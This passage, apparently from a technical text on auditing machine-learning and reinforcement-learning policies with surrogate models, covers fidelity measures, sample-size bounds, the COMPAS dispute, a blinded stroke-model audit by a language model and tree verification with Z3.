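An auditor can weight each disagreement by the return it loses, V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s)), instead of just counting disagreements. A simpler option is to compare the returns of the surrogate and the policy. Bastani and colleagues justified the weighting in VIPER with the task mentioned earlier, which they constructed so that the surrogate that agrees more with the policy gets a lower return.

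The task is a corridor. With a time limit of 30 steps, it has 19 cells, numbered from −9 to 9, and a run starts in cell 0. A step down from cell −8 leads to a prize of 30. Cell 9, at the right-hand end, holds a prize of 30 − α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. A run ends after either prize, or when the player walks off the left-hand end. The audited policy moves left eight times, steps down and earns 30. One surrogate always moves left, and the other always moves right. With α = 0.5, their scores are:

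| Measure | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the surrogate's own moves | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Agreement on the policy's own moves | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |
| Return lost, averaged over 30 steps | 1 | 0.017 |

"Always left" is wrong only in cell −8, where it walks past the prize. "Always right" is wrong everywhere except in the last cell, but it earns 98 percent of the policy's return. The proof by Bastani and colleagues gives disagreement rates of 1/30 and 29/30, which hold only if the 20 idle steps after the end of the run count as steps on which the policy would have moved left. Without the idle steps, the rates are 1/10 and 9/10, and the ranking is the same.

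"Always right" is the better surrogate for someone who wants to replace the policy, but it would be useless in an audit because it gets every one of the policy's moves wrong, as well as the prize the policy collects. "Always left" describes eight of the nine moves correctly but misses the only move that earns a reward. An auditor therefore needs both agreement and a reward-weighted measure, and should distrust a surrogate that does badly on either.

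Another problem with the ratio of returns is that it depends on where the reward scale has its zero. In Acrobot, where returns are negative, Garrido-Merchán measured −84.3 for the network and −85.1 for one of the rule lists. The ratio is 1.01, which looks like a small improvement even though the rules did slightly worse. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by rescaling returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the original network scores 1.

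A guarantee about return that rests on the disagreement rate alone is usually too weak to use. If ε is the rate, R the largest possible reward in one step and γ the discount factor, Garrido-Merchán proves that the returns of policy and surrogate differ by at most

2Rε / (1 − γ)².

The test case was a small grid world in which the player must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. With R = 0.99, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the bound on the difference in return is 990, while the actual difference was 0.073. The bound is so loose because it assumes that every disagreement reduces the return as much as possible. Using the actual effect of each disagreement instead made the bound about 13,700 times tighter in the median case, and equal to the true difference. But this calculation required a complete model of the environment and the value of all 16,944 reachable states. Without such a model, the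 practical way to find out how much the disagreements affect the return is to run the surrogate.

### From single steps to whole runs

A surrogate with 99 percent fidelity can still disagree with the policy at least once in most runs, because a run can have hundreds of steps. If disagreements occur independently with probability ε at each step, the chance that a run of T steps has none is (1 − ε)^T.

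| Agreement per step | Chance of no disagreement in 200 steps | In 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 90% |

For a 95 percent chance of matching the policy throughout a 200-step run, the surrogate may disagree only about once in 3,900 steps.

Real disagreements tend to cluster, which can change these figures greatly. If the surrogate disagrees on half the steps in 2 percent of runs and never in the others, the rate per step is still 1 percent, but 98 percent of runs are free of disagreement. In general, a rate of 1 percent per step is compatible with any share of clean runs from 0 to 99 percent. An auditor who cares about whole runs should count the clean runs directly instead of inferring their number from the rate per step.

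A surrogate can agree with the policy more often without performing better. Garrido-Merchán fitted rule lists to recorded actions in Lunar Lander and made the rules progressively finer. Agreement on held-out states rose, but the lists kept crashing the spacecraft, with returns between −467 and −240, compared with 221 for the network. DAgger was designed to reduce this drift, and with it the finest list reached a return of 155.

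Far less agreement can be enough when the surrogate is only used to suggest where to look for failures. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model to predict whole runs of a control policy, ranks situations by how likely they are to end in failure, and tests the highest-ranked ones in the real simulator. The model reproduced the policies' actions with an R² of 0.82 for parking a car, 0.79 for a simulated humanoid and 0.64 for a small car that steers by camera. *DreamTest* considers this sufficient because a false alarm wastes only one simulator run. A missed failure is more serious, because a situation that the model ranks too low may never be tested in the simulator.

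### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that an auditor tests the surrogate on n new inputs and finds no disagreement at all. The true rate p may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The auditor can reject every value of p for which this chance is below 5 percent. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

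Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 samples with no disagreement, the auditor can state with 95 percent confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 0.03 percent. After 300, the limit is 1 percent, which is too high to rule out the 0.25 percent pocket in the braking network. A sample of 300 random states would miss that pocket 47 percent of the time.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same calculation to tests that try to provoke harmful outputs from language models. Ruling out a rate of one in a hundred takes 299 clean trials, one in a thousand takes 2,995, one in a hundred thousand takes 299,572, and one in a million takes about 3 million. A small network that answers a thousand queries per second can complete 3 million trials in 50 minutes. If each trial is a one-minute simulated run, they take almost six years on one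 machine, and if each is a language model agent run at a dollar apiece, they cost $3 million. A single disagreement among the n samples raises the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so ruling out one in a million would then take about 4.7 million trials.

*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the formula to failures of reinforcement learning policies, counting each complete episode as one trial. About 45 episodes without a failure support the claim, at 90 percent confidence, that fewer than 5 percent of episodes fail. Making the same claim at 95 percent confidence requires 59 episodes.

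The rule rests on several assumptions that policy audits easily break. The auditor must fix the surrogate before drawing the test samples, since agreement on the data used to fit a tree is weak evidence of agreement on new data. Refitting the tree after each failed test until one passes also breaks the rule, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The samples must come from the same distribution as the inputs that the claim is about. Kaur points out that passing on one distribution sets no limit on the rate under another, unless the auditor knows something about how the two are related.

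The samples must also be independent, but successive states in a run are correlated. Kaur describes a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of samples in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. For 50 runs of 200 steps each, with no disagreement in any of the 10,000 states, even a modest ρ of 0.1 gives a divisor of 20.9. The data are then equivalent to about 480 independent samples, and the limit rises from 0.03 percent to roughly 0.6 percent. Because the correction is approximate, it is safer to treat each run as one sample and claim that fewer than 6 percent of runs contain a disagreement.

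An upper limit is also less informative than it may look. Kaur compares two hypotheses, a rate of one in a thousand and a rate of half that. A clean result on 520 trials is 0.77 times as likely under the first as under the second, so it barely helps to decide between them. More random sampling is an inefficient way to study rare disagreements. If there are few enough states to list, the auditor can skip the statistics and compare the surrogate and the policy on every state, as Garrido-Merchán did in the grid world.

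### A good copy or a good performer

Fidelity and accuracy conflict wherever the original model makes mistakes, because the surrogate can't match both the model and the correct answer. If a network classifies 90 percent of inputs correctly, a surrogate that copies it perfectly gets the other 10 percent wrong, and correcting all of those errors would lower its fidelity to 90 percent. Zhou called this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

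Bewley describes a 1995 framework that scored extracted rules on fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency. Rules are consistent if they stay similar when refitted on different samples. Consistency deserves more attention in audits than it gets. If two trees each agree with a policy on 99 percent of states but have different first splits, the auditor can't treat either split as the main factor in the policy's decisions.

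The grid world experiment shows that a surrogate can perform well and still mislead. Garrido-Merchán stopped the training of 15 networks early, extracted rules from each, and then edited the rules wherever a change raised the return. The edited programs reached the goal in every run, but they agreed with the original networks in only about 71 percent of states, weighted by how often the networks visited them. When the networks took their most likely action, they reached the goal only about 70 percent of the time, so anyone who read a program as a description of its network would have missed a failure rate of about 30 percent.

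Extraction methods that weight states by reward also favor performance over fidelity. In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) object that VIPER's loss never measures fidelity for its own sake. On a task in the strategy game StarCraft II in which two weak units fight a strong one, VIPER's explanations matched the agent only about 40 percent of the time. Their alternative subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the agent's and the surrogate's action probabilities. They report better agreement and better play than VIPER on three StarCraft II tasks. However, their objective still includes the return, so it is the kind of compromise Bewley advised against, and an auditor would want to give the penalty most of the weight.

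A surrogate can also match a network closely and miss what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studies this with networks that predict a number. The linearity score λ of a network f is the R² between f and g, the linear model that best imitates it:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

A score near 1 means a weighted sum of the inputs reproduces the network's outputs almost completely. Eshbaugh compared three models on each data set: the network, the linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs, and a baseline linear model fitted directly to the data.

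The first test used an artificial curve, y = x sin(x) plus noise. The network fitted it with an R² of 0.98, both linear models failed completely, and λ was −0.01, as it should be for such a curved function. The second test used medical insurance costs, and λ was 0.92, which most people would call high fidelity. Measured against the real costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the baseline 0.78 and the surrogate 0.67. The network beats the linear baseline by capturing curves and interactions, which a linear surrogate leaves out. The surrogate misses 8 percent of the network's variation, which is about as large as the network's 0.09 lead in R² over the baseline.

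The surrogate's score of 0.67 is surprisingly low, though. If both linear models are exact least-squares fits and all the scores come from the same data, the surrogate can score below the linear baseline only because of the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. A gap of 0.11 would mean that this part makes up most of the network's error of 0.13, and that a simple linear correction would raise the network's score to 0.98. It seems more likely that the fitting or the choice of test data produced some of the gap. Without that distortion, the surrogate would still lose the network's lead over the linear baseline, but the finding that it does worse than the baseline is less secure.

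In the third test, Eshbaugh trained networks on the middle 80 percent of the income range to predict Californian house prices, then tested them on the extremes. At the bottom, λ fell to 0.29. At the top, it was about 0.65, the same as in the middle, even though the network had become much worse at its task. The network's typical error rose from 0.519 in the middle to 0.927 at the top. As a result, the surrogate's error went from 0.199 higher than the network's to 0.086 lower.

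Eshbaugh mainly criticizes using surrogates to learn about the data, which is not an auditor's purpose. But the places where the network departs from the surrogate's simple rule still matter in an audit, because those departures may include a flaw. An auditor who measures a λ of 0.92 should list the inputs on which the two models differ most and examine the network's behavior on them.

### The price in readability

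Higher fidelity usually requires a larger surrogate. Garrido-Merchán derives how fast the size can grow for surrogates whose rules compare one input at a time with fixed thresholds. If the policy's boundary between two actions is slanted and the states are evenly spread over d inputs, the number of regions needed for a disagreement rate of ε grows in proportion to (1/ε)^(d−1). Halving the disagreement rate therefore doubles the number of regions with two inputs and multiplies it by 128 with eight. In the experiments, agreement passed 95 percent in cart-pole (four inputs) and Acrobot (six inputs) once each input was divided into eight intervals. In Lunar Lander, which has eight inputs, agreement levelled off near 78 percent even with twelve intervals per input.

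The choice of terms can matter more than the type of model. On another key-and-door task, trees that used the absolute coordinates of objects had a median of 359 or 387 leaves, depending on the fitting method. Trees that used relations such as "facing the key" needed 17 or 14, and a Prolog list with similar terms needed nine rules. The rule count leaves out some of the list's complexity, because one of its terms stands for a route-finding program that the reader has to trust or read separately.

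Counting nodes or rules works for comparing two trees, but not for comparing a tree with a formula or a small network. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every surrogate into plain Python, a sequence of simple operations without loops or library calls. They use the time the program takes to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision by hand, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

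One of their unfolded programs drives Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With position x and velocity v, it calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

- Push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- Do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- Push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

At x = −0.5 and v = −0.05, the scores are 1.63, −1.66 and 0.02, so the program pushes left. At the same position with v = 0.05, they are −1.45, 0.60 and 0.85, so it pushes right. In both cases it pushes the car the way it is already moving, which a reader can check with a calculator.

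Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 such policies, including linear models, ordinary and slanted trees, and very small neural networks. Before unfolding, models of the same type took almost the same time to run, because optimised library code masked differences in size. After unfolding, trees were easier to read than networks by the time measure, because a decision follows only one branch. By the size measure, a compact network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type was best on every task. A small network offered the best balance of reward and readability in Lunar Lander, and a tree did in Pong. The number of inputs was the strongest predictor of how readable a good policy could be, and none of the surrogates solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs.

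The two measurements, in bytes and milliseconds, broadly match earlier studies in which people compared types of model, but this study had no human participants. They also don't measure whether a reader understands what the inputs mean. The results are further limited for auditors because Kohler and colleagues kept the policy with the highest reward of each type and plotted readability against reward. Plotting readability against agreement instead would show how much more code an auditor has to read for each additional point of fidelity.

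## Which questions can a surrogate audit answer?

A surrogate that closely matches a policy shows how the policy's output depends on its inputs, which is enough to answer several questions an auditor is likely to have. Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and the first three examples below come from their paper, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*.

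- Which inputs move the output, and in which direction? In one model, drowsiness lowered the predicted risk of death, although drowsy stroke patients are known to do worse.
- Where does the output jump? In another, the predicted risk rose abruptly as soon as a patient was older than 69.
- Which groups or regions does the model treat unlike the rest? A third model gave women who had lost half of their field of vision a much lower risk than their other characteristics implied.
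- Does a forbidden input matter? The Chicago police scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting and stated that the score ignored race and sex. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, fitted a surrogate to the scores with race and sex among its inputs, and it gave them no weight.

The braking tree also provided answers to questions like these. It showed a jump at 60 metres and a region beyond it where speed made no difference.

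Ruling out the use of a forbidden input is harder than the Chicago example suggests. Suppose a lender's model ignores race but uses income, and average income differs between racial groups. A surrogate with access to both inputs puts all its weight on income, yet the groups still get different average scores. If the auditor's data lacks income, the surrogate gives weight to race instead, because race is the best available proxy for income. Tan and colleagues point out that removing race from a model's inputs doesn't remove the bias and makes it harder to find, because it spreads over every input that correlates with race. They therefore include race in their surrogates, and treat zero weight on race as a sign that the model neither uses race nor is biased by it. The lender example shows that zero weight doesn't establish the absence of bias, since average scores can still differ between groups.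 An auditor has to check separately whether the output changes when only race changes, and how far average outputs differ between groups.

A surrogate can't show whether a pattern the policy has learned is true, because the auditor fits it to the policy's outputs, not to what happened afterwards. Checking that requires other evidence. In the Chicago study, a second model fitted to actual shootings gave weight to inputs that the police score did not use. Those inputs carry information about who gets involved in shootings, which querying the score could not have revealed.

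A surrogate also cannot establish intent. The braking network might coast beyond 60 metres because its developer wanted to avoid false alarms, because the training data contained no fast driving, or because of a programming mistake. The tree would be identical in all these cases. An auditor has to examine the training data and design documents, or ask the developer, to find out the reason.

### A blinded test with planted flaws

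Liu and Yang tested how well an auditor can answer such questions with queries alone. Their models make single predictions, so the results don't cover problems that build up over a run.

The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. The models used 25 facts recorded at enrolment, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Some models predicted whether a patient would die within six months, and others predicted whether a patient would be dead or dependent at six months. For each outcome, Liu and Yang trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (an additive model built from many small trees), a set of gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They trained on the 11,749 patients who enrolled before April 1995 and kept the 7,686 later patients for testing.

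They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight models by altering the output, which was the log-odds of the predicted risk p, or ln(p / (1 − p)):

- One copy subtracted 1 from the log-odds of patients who met two or three chosen conditions, which lowers a risk of 50 percent to 27 percent. These groups contained 6 to 13 percent of the training patients.
- Another reversed the effect of an established risk factor.
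- The third added or subtracted 1 above an arbitrary cut point in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke began.

Including the clean originals, there were 32 models. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each one three times in separate sessions. Its only tool ran short programs, which could request the audited model's log-odds for any patients GPT-6 Astra made up. The prompt asked for a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships. It named the three kinds of problem to report but didn't mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first run and had a program apply them.

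The surrogates matched the models' log-odds with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a surrogate that an analyst fitted by a standard method. The match was best for logistic regression (0.995) and worst for neural networks (0.941). The surrogates were also three times as long as the analyst's, with a median of 128 terms against 42. Liu and Yang write that one can test the longer surrogate, but that a clinician cannot take it in at a glance.

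GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and listed it first in 68 of those. All three failures were on the same model, a logistic regression with the effect of visuospatial disorder reversed, which was the smallest of the reversals. Since the three runs on each model always agreed, the result amounts to 23 successes in 24 independent trials, with a 95 percent interval of 80 to 99 percent. A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but the people who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, which GPT-6 Astra had to supply from its own knowledge.

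The main weakness was the number of other problems in the reports. GPT-6 Astra listed 1,132 problems in total, with more per run on the clean models (17.3) than on the flawed ones (10.0). Of the 1,089 that the program could check against the audited model, 60 percent failed. To pass, a reported step or group difference had to be at least 0.25 in log-odds, and a reported reversal had to show up in the factor's average effect. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang sorted the failures:

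| Kind of report | Checkable | Passed | Real, but too small | True only of some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Unusual group | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failures were therefore real but small steps, which are common in tree-based models because their outputs always change in steps. The reports of wrong directions were far less reliable. At least 21 of the 22 that passed were the planted reversals, one for each run that found one, so at most one of the other 92 passed. An auditor can trust a claim that the output jumps at a certain age much more than a claim that a risk factor affects the output in the wrong direction.

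The unexpected relationships can be used to test whether describing a model also teaches us about the world. On the clean models, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships that were not already established. Only 68 of them (11 percent) held in the later patients, compared with 6 percent for random pairs of inputs with random directions. A simple regression scan of the training data produced a shorter list of its strongest candidates, and 28 percent of those held. When Liu and Yang first discarded every relationship that failed the same test on the training data, the two methods were about equal, at 33 and 30 percent. Some of the relationships that failed may be true but too weak to show up in about 7,600 patients. Still, apart from the established risk factors, a faithful description of these models was mostly noise.

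Access to the weights made little difference in a small comparison. For the two clean neural networks, the mean R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. The wider dispute about levels of access belongs in the discussion of uncooperative developers.

Liu and Yang name several limits. They tested one language model on one data set, which is public and much studied, so GPT-6 Astra may have known some of the results. The planted flaws were large and artificial, and their types were announced, so the test doesn't show how well an auditor would find a type of flaw that nobody had mentioned. Liu and Yang chose the thresholds for classifying failed reports afterwards. The design also doesn't show how much the surrogates contributed, because each run produced the surrogate and the list of problems together, and GPT-6 Astra may have found the flaws through direct queries.

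### How many queries does a group comparison need?

Some audits need a number rather than a list of problems, such as how much worse a model works for one group of people than for another. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, studied how many queries this takes. Their measure starts from the AUC of a group, which is the chance that the model scores a random positive example in that group above a random negative one. The disparity is the difference

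ΔAUC = AUC₀ − AUC₁.

For a hate speech detector, the positive examples are hateful comments, and the groups might be comments about white people and about Black people. Hartmann and colleagues trained such a detector on data in which they deliberately corrupted more of the labels for comments about Black people, which produced a disparity of about 0.14. They then fitted BERT, a small language model, to the detector's scores as a surrogate, using more and more queries.

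The surrogate's scores agreed well with the detector's after a few hundred queries, but its estimate of the disparity became reliable only after roughly 500 to 750. Before that, it often identified the disadvantaged group correctly but was far off on the size of the gap. Close agreement on average scores doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the difference between groups, because the surrogate's errors may be larger for one group or may change how comments rank. The figure of 500 to 750 comes from one kind of detector and may not hold for others.

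Hartmann and colleagues found a way to use surrogates that are not yet accurate. Their method fits two surrogates, each within 0.01 of the audited model's score on every input queried so far. Within that limit, one makes the disparity as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible, so the true value should lie between them. The method then queries the inputs on which the two surrogates disagree most, refits both, and repeats until the interval is narrow. The table compares this method with random sampling that keeps each group's share constant. The second task was to audit GPT-4.1-mini for a disparity between men and women when it judged people's occupations from short biographies.

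| Task | Error allowed | Queries with two surrogates | Queries with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

These are the numbers of queries at which the average error over 20 runs fell below the limit. The method does save queries, but its intervals are not always reliable. On hate speech, they contained the true disparity at least 95 percent of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, which differs much more from BERT, they contained it only 33 to 37 percent of the time and missed it by about 0.01 on average. The true disparity for GPT-4.1-mini was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an audit with an error of 0.02 might not establish that there is a disparity. The method also needs the correct label and the group for every example, and hours of computing on a graphics processor.

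### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now equivant), scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts in the United States use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The formula is secret, and the outsiders who studied COMPAS couldn't submit invented defendants, so they had to fit their surrogates to scores it had already issued.

The best-known attempt is *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a defendant got a medium or high score rather than a low one. The inputs were race, sex, age band, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years.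 ProPublica wrote that this test "isolated the effect of race", and reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score.

The published coefficients show where that figure comes from. A white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no earlier offences and no later one has an 18 percent chance of a medium or high score, and an otherwise identical Black man has a 26 percent chance. For men under 25 with five earlier offences, the chance is 76 percent if they are white and 83 percent if they are Black, a relative increase of only 10 percent. The headline figure therefore applies to defendants who would usually get a low score.

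Northpointe disputed the analysis, as did Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. The objection that matters most for surrogates comes from Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They argue that ProPublica made a wrong assumption about age and that its regression attributed an effect of age to race.

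To find the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues started from Northpointe's guide to COMPAS. According to its formula, a higher current age and a higher age at first arrest both lower the score, and everything else can only raise it. The lowest score at any age should therefore belong to people with a first arrest and nothing else against them, and should reflect age alone. If the formula were right, these lowest scores would fall along a straight line, but the line they follow bends. In the raw score, from which COMPAS calculates the 1 to 10 scale, each year of age takes off 0.056 points up to the age of 33, then 0.032 up to 50, and 0.021 after that. The researchers found this mismatch between the documentation and the system with a partial surrogate, without querying COMPAS. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) quotes Northpointe's reply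 that the guide's formula was only an informal description.

The first version of Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) wrongly stated that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. ProPublica's regression uses three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), which the paper's own appendix reproduces. The published version refers only to "a specific form for age". The objection still has force because the bands are coarse. The median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. On the reconstructed curve, those six years make a difference of 0.34 points, but the regression treats both ages as the same, so it can attribute some of the difference to race.

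How much of the race effect this explains is less clear. Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the rest from criminal history and age, with and without race. The typical error of their linear model was 0.562 with race and 0.572 without. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are accounted for. But a small change in error can hide a sizeable effect. If race were a single yes-or-no input with effect b, and both models were least-squares fits to the same data, adding race could lower the squared error by at most b²/4. Then

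b² ≥ 4 × (0.572² − 0.562²) ≈ 0.045, so b ≥ 0.21.

For a young defendant, an effect of 0.21 points is equivalent to an age difference of almost four years. A rerun of ProPublica's regression with the same age bands on slightly different data gave a coefficient of 0.521 for Black defendants, a little higher than ProPublica's 0.477.

Neither side could settle the matter with the data they had. The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of them are not used in the risk scores. Rudin and colleagues count 26 items that feed the general score, and the public data covers only four of them. The missing 22 concern work, education and drug use. If the answers to these differ between racial groups, a surrogate fitted without them will give weight to race even if the formula never uses it. The reconstruction of the age curve has a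 similar weakness, because it assumes that at almost every age somebody had the lowest possible score on all the missing items. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify this.

ProPublica's other main finding comes from comparing scores directly with outcomes, so it doesn't depend on the regression or on any assumption about age. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45 percent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had received a low score. Rudin and colleagues respond that even a rule based only on age, which predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger, wrongly flags Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants. That accounts for part of the 22-point gap, and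 they cite work in which a simple model using age and earlier offences produced a gap as large as that of COMPAS. Whether such a gap is unfair is a moral question, which auditors would not settle by building a better surrogate. Rudin and colleagues also credit ProPublica with publishing the data and code they needed to find the problems in its analysis.

### A model of the score beside a model of the outcome

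Distill-and-Compare, the method of Tan and colleagues, tests whether outcomes justify the way a score uses each input, which a surrogate alone can't show. It fits two readable additive models of the same type, one to the scores and one to the actual outcomes, using the same people and inputs. Each model has a curve for every input, and the auditor compares the two models' curves. Where the score's curve is higher, the score assigns more risk than the outcomes justify. Confidence intervals show which differences are larger than chance would produce.

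Tan and colleagues first tested their approach on scores for which they could check the results. One was a published formula that estimates the risk that a person stopped by the New York police is carrying a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for signs of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. Using data from 126,457 stops with 40 inputs, the surrogate recovered these weights exactly and gave the other inputs zero weight. For a Chicago score, it correctly separated the eight inputs that the police said they used from the eight they said they didn't.

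On COMPAS, the two models agreed about the effect of earlier offences but not about sex, race or extreme ages. According to the comparison, COMPAS overstates risk for women and Black defendants and understates it for men and white defendants. ProPublica's figures support the result for sex, since 47.5 percent of the women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men. They don't support the result for race, because Black defendants reoffended at a higher rate than white defendants in every risk category. Tan and colleagues add that the recorded outcomes may reflect discrimination, in which case matching them perfectly would not make the score fair.

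The surrogate for COMPAS was also a poor match. Its typical error was 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and a random forest, a much more flexible model, did no better. Adding another 3,000 scored defendants reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. This suggests that inputs were missing, and Tan and colleagues devised a test for that. If the data lack an important input, the surrogate and the model of actual outcomes should do badly on the same people, so their errors should be correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores they studied. The test can detect only missing inputs that affect both the score and the outcome. It would miss an input that changes the score but is unrelated to reoffending, which an auditor would particularly want to know about.

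The missing inputs make it risky to read much into a single curve. The surrogate of Tan and colleagues shows a low COMPAS risk for defendants aged 18 and 19, whereas in the reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues, age raises the score most for the youngest defendants. Tan and colleagues suggest that COMPAS may be unable to represent how youth combines with other factors, and note that only 3 percent of the defendants in the data were between 18 and 20. Rudin and colleagues object that age can stand in for the missing answers when a surrogate is fitted to incomplete data. Both explanations are plausible, and the scores on file aren't enough to decide between them.

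### Checking a finding on the policy itself

The working rule for surrogate audits is to use the surrogate to generate possible findings, then check each one by querying the audited policy. For example, two queries about the same invented defendant, once aged 19 and once aged 25, with all other answers unchanged, could show whether that age difference changes the policy's output. Liu and Yang recommend the same division of labour, with a program checking every proposed finding before a person reads it.

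To check a finding, the auditor has to turn it into a prediction about specific outputs. For a claim about direction, they take several hundred realistic cases, change only the variable in question and record how often the output moves the predicted way. For a claim about a jump, they query the model just below and just above the cut point. A claim about an unusual group takes four queries per case. To test the claim about women with a loss of vision, for example, the auditor queries the model with each patient as a woman and as a man, with and without the loss. If the effects of sex and vision loss are additive, losing vision changes the log-odds by the same amount for both sexes. In the flawed model, the change for women was 1 lower than it would otherwise have been.

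The auditor should decide beforehand how large an effect has to be to count. In the stroke study, 412 reports failed only because the effect they described was below the threshold. A lower threshold would have turned many of them into confirmed findings without making any of them more important. The altered inputs also have to be possible. A patient can't be fully alert and unconscious at the same time, and a model's output for such a patient reveals nothing about its outputs for real ones. When a policy acts over many steps, querying it in one state confirms only what it does in that state. The auditor still has to run the policy to find out whether it ever reaches that state and what happens next.

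These checks remove false findings, but they can't find what the surrogate missed. No report included the reversed effect of visuospatial disorder, so there was nothing to check, and the small pocket in the braking network would be missed in the same way. An auditor can say that a confirmed finding is true of the policy, but a short list of findings isn't evidence that the policy has few flaws.

The rule also requires someone who can run the queries. Journalists and academics could not run them on COMPAS. But in the reply that Rudin and colleagues quote, Northpointe states that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables, the logic and the scoring process. If so, Broward County could have found out in minutes how COMPAS scores 19-year-olds.

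## Does a proof about the surrogate hold for the original policy?

An auditor can check a finding about particular states by querying the policy in those states. But a proof about a surrogate can cover infinitely many states, and no number of queries can confirm that it holds for the policy. Bastani and colleagues nevertheless built VIPER mainly for proofs, because trees are much easier to verify than networks. VIPER extracts trees by giving critical states extra weight.

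### Why trees are easy to verify

A leaf of a decision tree applies to every state that meets the conditions on the path to it, and each condition is a linear inequality. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the braking tree ever outputs "coast" when an obstacle is less than 70 metres away and the speed is over 35 m/s. A program adds these two conditions to those of each "coast" leaf and searches for a state that satisfies all of them. The leaf for distances over 60 metres contains such states, for example 65 metres and 38 m/s. If no "coast" leaf contained any, that would prove the tree never outputs "coast" under these conditions.

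Many networks also consist of linear pieces, but too many to check one by one. Their basic unit, the ReLU, is either on, passing along a positive input, or off, outputting zero. A network with 300 of these units can therefore have up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, a number with 91 digits. By comparison, the 769-node tree that plays Atari Pong perfectly has 385 leaves. Network verifiers can rule out large groups of combinations at once, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially with the number of units.

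### A tree that lost at Pong

A proof about a whole run also needs equations for how the environment responds. Bastani and colleagues had none for Atari Pong, so they wrote a toy version with a wall in place of the opponent. The state has five numbers, two each for the ball's position and velocity and one for the paddle's position. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, the paddle is 8 units long, and the ball moves up or down by at least one unit per step. The player loses if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle.

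They wanted to prove that the tree never loses. Since a game can go on forever, they proved instead that in each round, a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. That is enough time for even the slowest ball to travel down the screen and back up. Each return counts as a new start, so the result covers games of any length.

The extracted tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues wrote its rules and the ball's movement as linear inequalities for each of the 40 steps, and added the condition that the ball does not return. They gave these conditions to Z3, a solver that either finds values satisfying all of them or proves that none exist. Z3 found values showing that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss it.

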